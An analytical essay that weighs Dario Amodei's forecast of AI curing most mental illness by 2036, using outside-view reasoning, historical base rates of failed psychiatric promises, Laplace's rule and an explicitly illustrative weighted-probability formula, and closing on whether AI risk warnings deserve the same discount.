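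One problem is that people use the term "outside view" too loosely. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, lists eight things that people call taking the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to a crowd and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and he wants people to drop the term and say what they are doing. A reviewer on the same website thought the general distinction was too useful to give up, and that it would be enough to ask people what they mean by it.

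Kokotajlo's list helps sort the replies to Amodei. Anyone can check Eric Topol's appeal to precedent against past cases, but Marcus's phrase "absolute fantasy" contains nothing to count.

### Will AI spread like electricity?

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) thinks the fundamental disagreement is over whether AI is "normal". In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor said that it is. They place it with electricity, the car and the internet, so they do not mean that it is unimportant.

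*AI as Normal Technology* argues that a technology passes through several stages, each with its own speed limit. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates four stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, early adoption, and the slow adaptation of organisations to it. He sees a big gap between AI models and useful products, and expects the full effects to take decades.

Electricity in factories is his main example. Owners who replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took most of them decades.

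Medicine has even more such limits than manufacturing. A drug company has to run trials, and it also needs factories, regulatory staff and a sales force of several thousand people, according to MIT Technology Review (summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). The magazine adds that the technology industry has never built a successful drug company. Chris Boshoff, the chief scientific officer of Pfizer, says his company uses AI "for everything", from drafting documents to summarising safety reports from 140 countries, but he expects change to be gradual. Pfizer hopes to double the number of promising drugs it can successfully test in late-stage trials. That would be a great success for a drug company, but it is far short of a tenfold speed-up.

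The drug industry, however, has been quick to start using AI. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026) reports that nine of the ten largest drug companies already work with Anthropic. Anthropic's founders told investors that their tools can cut the time needed to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes", as Constantin noted. This use of AI needs nobody's permission, and it shortens the paperwork after a trial but not the trial itself. AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI spreads slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

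In his 2024 essay, Amodei acknowledges five limits on what AI can do: the speed of the physical world, missing data, inherently unpredictable problems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He borrows from economics the idea that more of one thing helps only until something else runs short. For example, an air force with no spare planes gains little from extra pilots. But he thinks AI would gradually find ways around most of the shortages, such as by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments or by improving the clinical trial system.

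He has a good reason for rejecting the comparison with electricity. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, so owners had to wait for people to work out how to use it. Powerful AI, as he defines it, would do the redesigning itself. He describes it as a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments, directs robots or human assistants and invents new methods. Every earlier promise of a cure depended on a limited number of human scientists. If that limit was what slowed medicine, past success rates are a poor guide to a world with millions of AI scientists that never tire.

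Amodei also argues that medicine is unusual because doctors generally use new drugs once they exist, whereas fear and regulation held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Hepatitis C is evidence against this, since eight years after the new tablets arrived, only about a fifth of infected people had received them. But a cure can exist long before most patients receive it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more relevant to whether patients will be well in 2036 than to whether anyone will have found a cure.

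More talent would probably have helped psychiatry somewhat. Better scientists might have noticed much earlier that studies of a few hundred people could not find genes with weak effects. But they would still have had to wait for a cheap way to read the DNA of many thousands of people, which came from outside psychiatry. Amodei could fairly answer that he expects AI to invent such tools.

In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) put AI in another class, that of social technologies. They complain that some writers treat advanced AI less as a technology than as a magical solvent for human institutions. Amodei's essay is more careful, but his forecast still depends on institutions changing quickly.

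### Would science cure most mental illness in a century anyway?

Amodei's deadline for curing mental illness depends on his guesses that science would need a century without AI and that AI would speed it up tenfold. The table shows how many years the cures would take after powerful AI arrives, under different guesses for both.

| Years needed without AI | Research 5 times faster | 10 times faster | 20 times faster |
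|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 200 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 300 | 60 | 30 | 15 |

If the cures would actually take 300 years without AI, a tenfold speed-up would still leave 30 years of work. They would arrive in the 2050s even if powerful AI appeared tomorrow.

Amodei supports his guess of a century by pointing to the enormous progress in neuroscience, where researchers did not know how neurons fire until the 1950s. But patients' lives have improved much less than the science has. In his 2022 book *Healing*, which Harrington quotes, Thomas Insel wrote that while researchers mapped the genes for schizophrenia, people with the illness were still dying 20 years early.

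General paresis is the best example in support of Amodei's premise. It went from unexplained to curable in less than 70 years, though it turned out to have a single cause.

The lack of later cures does not rule out a rate of progress that would cure half of all such illnesses within a century. Amodei names depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder, and researchers have cured none of them in the 70 years or so since the first drugs. Curing half of such illnesses in a century would require each to have about a 0.7% chance of being cured in any given year. At that rate, the chance of no cure for any of the four in 70 years is about 1 in 7 if they are unrelated, and about 6 in 10 if they are so closely linked that all would be cured together.

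Now suppose it would take 300 years to cure half of such illnesses. The chance of no cure so far would then be about 50% if the illnesses are unrelated and 85% if they are linked. These chances are 1.4 to 3.6 times as high as they would be if the figure were 100 years. The lack of cures therefore makes 300 years more believable, but it hardly rules out 100.

This calculation assumes that a cure is equally likely every year. If knowledge builds up, a cure should become more likely over time. The genetic findings since 2009 are a reason to expect this, although the results of antipsychotic trials did not improve in sixty years.

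Amodei could also reply that AI might deliver 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, an idea he is open to but admits may sound absurd. Many projects could run side by side, so the total time would depend mainly on the unavoidable delay in each. It would then hardly matter whether the work would take 100 years or 300 without AI. This reply works only if the path to a cure has few steps that must be done in order. If researchers need 15 experiments in a row, each building on the last and taking two years, they will need 30 years however many copies of the AI are at work.

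He counts prevention as well as cure, and suggests that parents could prevent most mental illness by screening embryos. Screening can't help meet a 2036 deadline, because a child from an embryo screened in 2030 would then be about five, and schizophrenia usually begins in the late teens or twenties. It would also do nothing for people who are already ill.

### Counting the missed promises

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a chance from a small number of cases. If something has happened *s* times in *n* attempts, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). It assumes that, before anyone has seen a case, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. It therefore gives one half when there are no cases.

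Of the 14 psychiatric promises with a definite score, three came true, one partly came true and ten failed. If only the three count as successes, Laplace's rule gives a 4/16, or 25%, chance that the next such promise will come true. But none of the three successes was a scientific advance. Nathan Kline made a cautious estimate for drugs already on sale, President Kennedy promised a drop in the number of hospital patients, and Insel predicted that no cure would arrive within five years.

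Without those three and Kennedy's partly kept promise of community services, ten promises remain. They include a cure for schizophrenia, a blood test, a new diagnostic manual and a lower suicide rate. All ten failed, so the rule gives 1/12, or about 8%.

Ten failures in a row leave the true success rate uncertain. If it were 20%, ten promises would all fail about one time in nine. On Laplace's assumptions, there is still a 5% chance that the true rate is above 24%. One success would also have changed the estimate a good deal. If the FDA had approved psilocybin and MDMA on time, Laplace's rule would have given 2/12, or 17%.

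The ten cases are not independent either. Three of them concern the same national suicide rate. Herbert Pardes's "great change" rested partly on the blood test for melancholia, and both the new manual and the gene-based drugs depended on much the same discoveries. Counting each of these groups once leaves six cases, for which the rule gives 1/8, or 12.5%. The estimate goes up because, with less evidence, it stays closer to Laplace's starting point of one half.

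A starting probability of one half is far too high for a promise to end mental illness, and too low for a promise that a single drug will be approved. Also, nobody chose the sample by a fixed rule, and historians and critics remember spectacular failures better than modest ones. The 8% is therefore a rough starting point for promises about as difficult as those ten, and a harder promise should start lower.

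### What if AI really is different?

All of these promises date from a time when people did the research. A forecaster who takes Amodei's argument seriously, without being sure of it, can mix two estimates:

P = *w* · *a* + (1 − *w*) · *h*

The weight on AI being different, *w*, is the chance that by about 2030 AI runs most biomedical research and makes it roughly ten times faster. The chance of the promised outcome is *a* if that happens and *h*, for history, if it does not.

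An example is the promise to cure one major mental illness by November 2036. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Here *h* is 0.03, lower than the 8% from Laplace's rule because a cure is harder than most of what the ten promises offered. The value of *a* is 0.40, because even a tenfold speed-up may not be enough. If *w* is 0.25, then P = 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.03, or about 0.12. The table shows P for different values of *w* and *a*, with *h* fixed at 0.03.

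| Weight on AI being different (*w*) | P if *a* = 0.10 | P if *a* = 0.40 | P if *a* = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.10 | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 7% | 22% | 37% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 31% | 53% |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 70% |

The historical part of the formula supplies only about 2 of the 12 percentage points. Doubling *h* to 0.06 raises the answer from about 12% to 15%, while doubling *w* to 0.50 raises it to 22%. People who disagree about Amodei's forecast will therefore get further by discussing whether AI will take over research than by refining the base rate. History matters in that discussion too, because Insel, Markram and others also believed that new tools made their case different.

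Kokotajlo criticises this kind of calculation. He has often seen people combine several methods in a weighted sum with weights chosen by intuition, and he says that research on forecasting does not support the practice. The formula is sound, because AI will either be different in the defined sense or not, but he is right that *w* is a guess. A result of 12% should not persuade anyone who thinks *w* is 0.9, though two people can use the calculation to find which number they disagree about.

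We already have some evidence about *w*. AI has proved famous theorems that experts expected to remain unproved for decades, so it can do original research where a computer can check the answer. It did badly in two recent tests of more open-ended research. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported in September that Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may work as a new way of editing genes. Amodei's argument depends on discoveries of this type, and he thinks biologists make about one a year. A single candidate is weak evidence, because most natural mechanisms never become useful tools.

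If AI produced several confirmed tools as important as CRISPR in one year, that would be much stronger evidence. Suppose such a year is five times as likely if AI is different as it is if AI is not. A weight of 0.25 would then rise to about 0.63, and the chance of one cure would rise from 12% to 26%. Equally strong evidence that AI is not different, perhaps several years of powerful models with no such tools, would reduce the weight from 0.25 to 0.06 and the chance from 12% to 5%.

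### Four claims, from modest to grand

The same method gives very different answers for claims that people often treat as the same. Each claim below has a deadline of November 2036, and all the inputs are again illustrative.

| Claim | *a* | *h* | P if *w* = 0.05 | P if *w* = 0.25 | P if *w* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FDA approves an AI-designed psychiatric drug | 0.90 | 0.30 | 33% | 45% | 75% |
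| A new treatment for depression or schizophrenia beats placebo by an effect size of at least 0.8 in two large trials | 0.70 | 0.10 | 13% | 25% | 55% |
| Researchers find a cure for one major mental illness | 0.40 | 0.03 | 5% | 12% | 31% |
| Most mental illness is a thing of the past | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 3% | 8% |

**An approved drug.** One drug could win approval without a revolution. If five AI-designed psychiatric drugs entered Phase 1 soon and each had the field's usual 8.8% chance of approval, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 37%. An *h* of 0.30 allows for the short time left and for the possibility that the drugs' failures are correlated. Success in Phase 2 would be the most useful news, because about half of the programmes that pass it go on to win approval, according to Chancellor's figures for all fields. If no AI-designed psychiatric drug has entered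 Phase 2 by about 2032, the claim will almost certainly fail. The FDA's decision on zasocitinib in 2027 should change the estimate very little, because the drug treats psoriasis and acts on a known target.

An effect size of 0.8 would be large, more than two and a half times the average for antidepressants. One good trial should not change the estimate much, as emraclidine showed, but it should change a lot if a second team repeats the result in a larger trial. Drugs this strong could also be found quickly, since a trial with about 25 patients per group would usually detect one. If AI companies have run many such trials by 2032 and found no effect this large, that will be real evidence against the claim.

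If researchers want two years of follow-up to confirm a cure, patients must finish treatment by late 2034. The most important early sign would be an explanation of what causes the illness, even in a minority of patients, together with a treatment that removes the cause, as happened with syphilis and penicillin. Neither a longer list of risk genes nor a drug that people had to keep taking would be enough.

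**The end of mental illness.** Amodei's promise in the video requires cures for several illnesses, and the cures must reach most people with those illnesses. Someone who puts *w* at 0.75 still gets an estimate of only 8%. An estimate above 50% at that weight would require an *a* of about 0.67, which means being fairly confident of the hundred-year premise as well. A proven cure for one illness by about 2031 would raise the estimate sharply, because it would support both the premise and the idea that AI is different. If no illness has a cure by 2033, there will be no time left for the rest.

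Readers can substitute their own numbers, but it is hard to choose believable ones that make the last claim nearly as likely as the first. When an AI-designed psychiatric drug wins approval, people may present it as a sign that the larger promise is coming true. With the numbers used here, one approval is fairly likely even if AI changes nothing fundamental, so it would be only weak evidence for the larger promise.

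### Do warnings deserve the same discount?

Anthropic predicts large benefits from AI and also warns of its dangers. As pharmaphorum noted, the company's prospectus sets out its plans in medicine and repeats its warning of "existential risks to humanity" from AI. Amodei wrote in 2024 that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad its risks could be. Should someone who doubts the cures doubt the warnings just as much?

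Taw's class includes predictions of harm from AI, since it covers new worlds "good or evil" alike. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a better argument for doubting such predictions in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They point out that some widely predicted harms, such as the manipulation of elections by AI, have not materialised. If AI spreads slowly, society also has time to notice dangers and respond, so they consider early action against catastrophic harm premature. A sympathetic reviewer in Jotwell says this argument does not extend to laws against present harms of generative AI, among which the reviewer counts misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs.

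On the other side, AI Futures objects to labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving them less attention. It also argues that people should prepare for dangers before they become immediate. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), another reply, calls for urgent work on governance and on making AI do what people intend. Its author suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the reason for the essay's popularity doesn't affect whether they are right, just as Amodei's share sale doesn't affect whether he is right.

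In the formula, *w* should be about the same for promises and warnings. Anyone who gives AI a 25% chance of taking over scientific research when thinking about cures can't consistently give it 1% when thinking about danger. The other two numbers can differ greatly. A cure has to work in the human body, pass its trials and win over regulators and doctors, while someone who uses AI to break into a computer network needs no approval and has to succeed only once. Much of the discount on cures comes from slow institutions, and that part shouldn't be applied to harms that bypass them. Harms that need wide adoption or a lot of new machinery should still be discounted.

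Warnings are also harder to score, because people act on them. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the worst damage never happened. Somebody who looked only at the outcome would call the warning a false alarm. But anyone who has issued a mistaken warning can claim that people heeded it. Scoring a warning fairly depends on what would have happened without the response, and often nobody knows that.

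A promise and a warning can call for different responses even when they are equally likely to come true. A 3% chance that mental illness will be gone by 2036 gives patients no reason to stop treatment and governments no reason to train fewer psychiatrists. But a 3% chance of a catastrophe within ten years would justify expensive precautions, just as most people insure their homes against fires that are much less likely.
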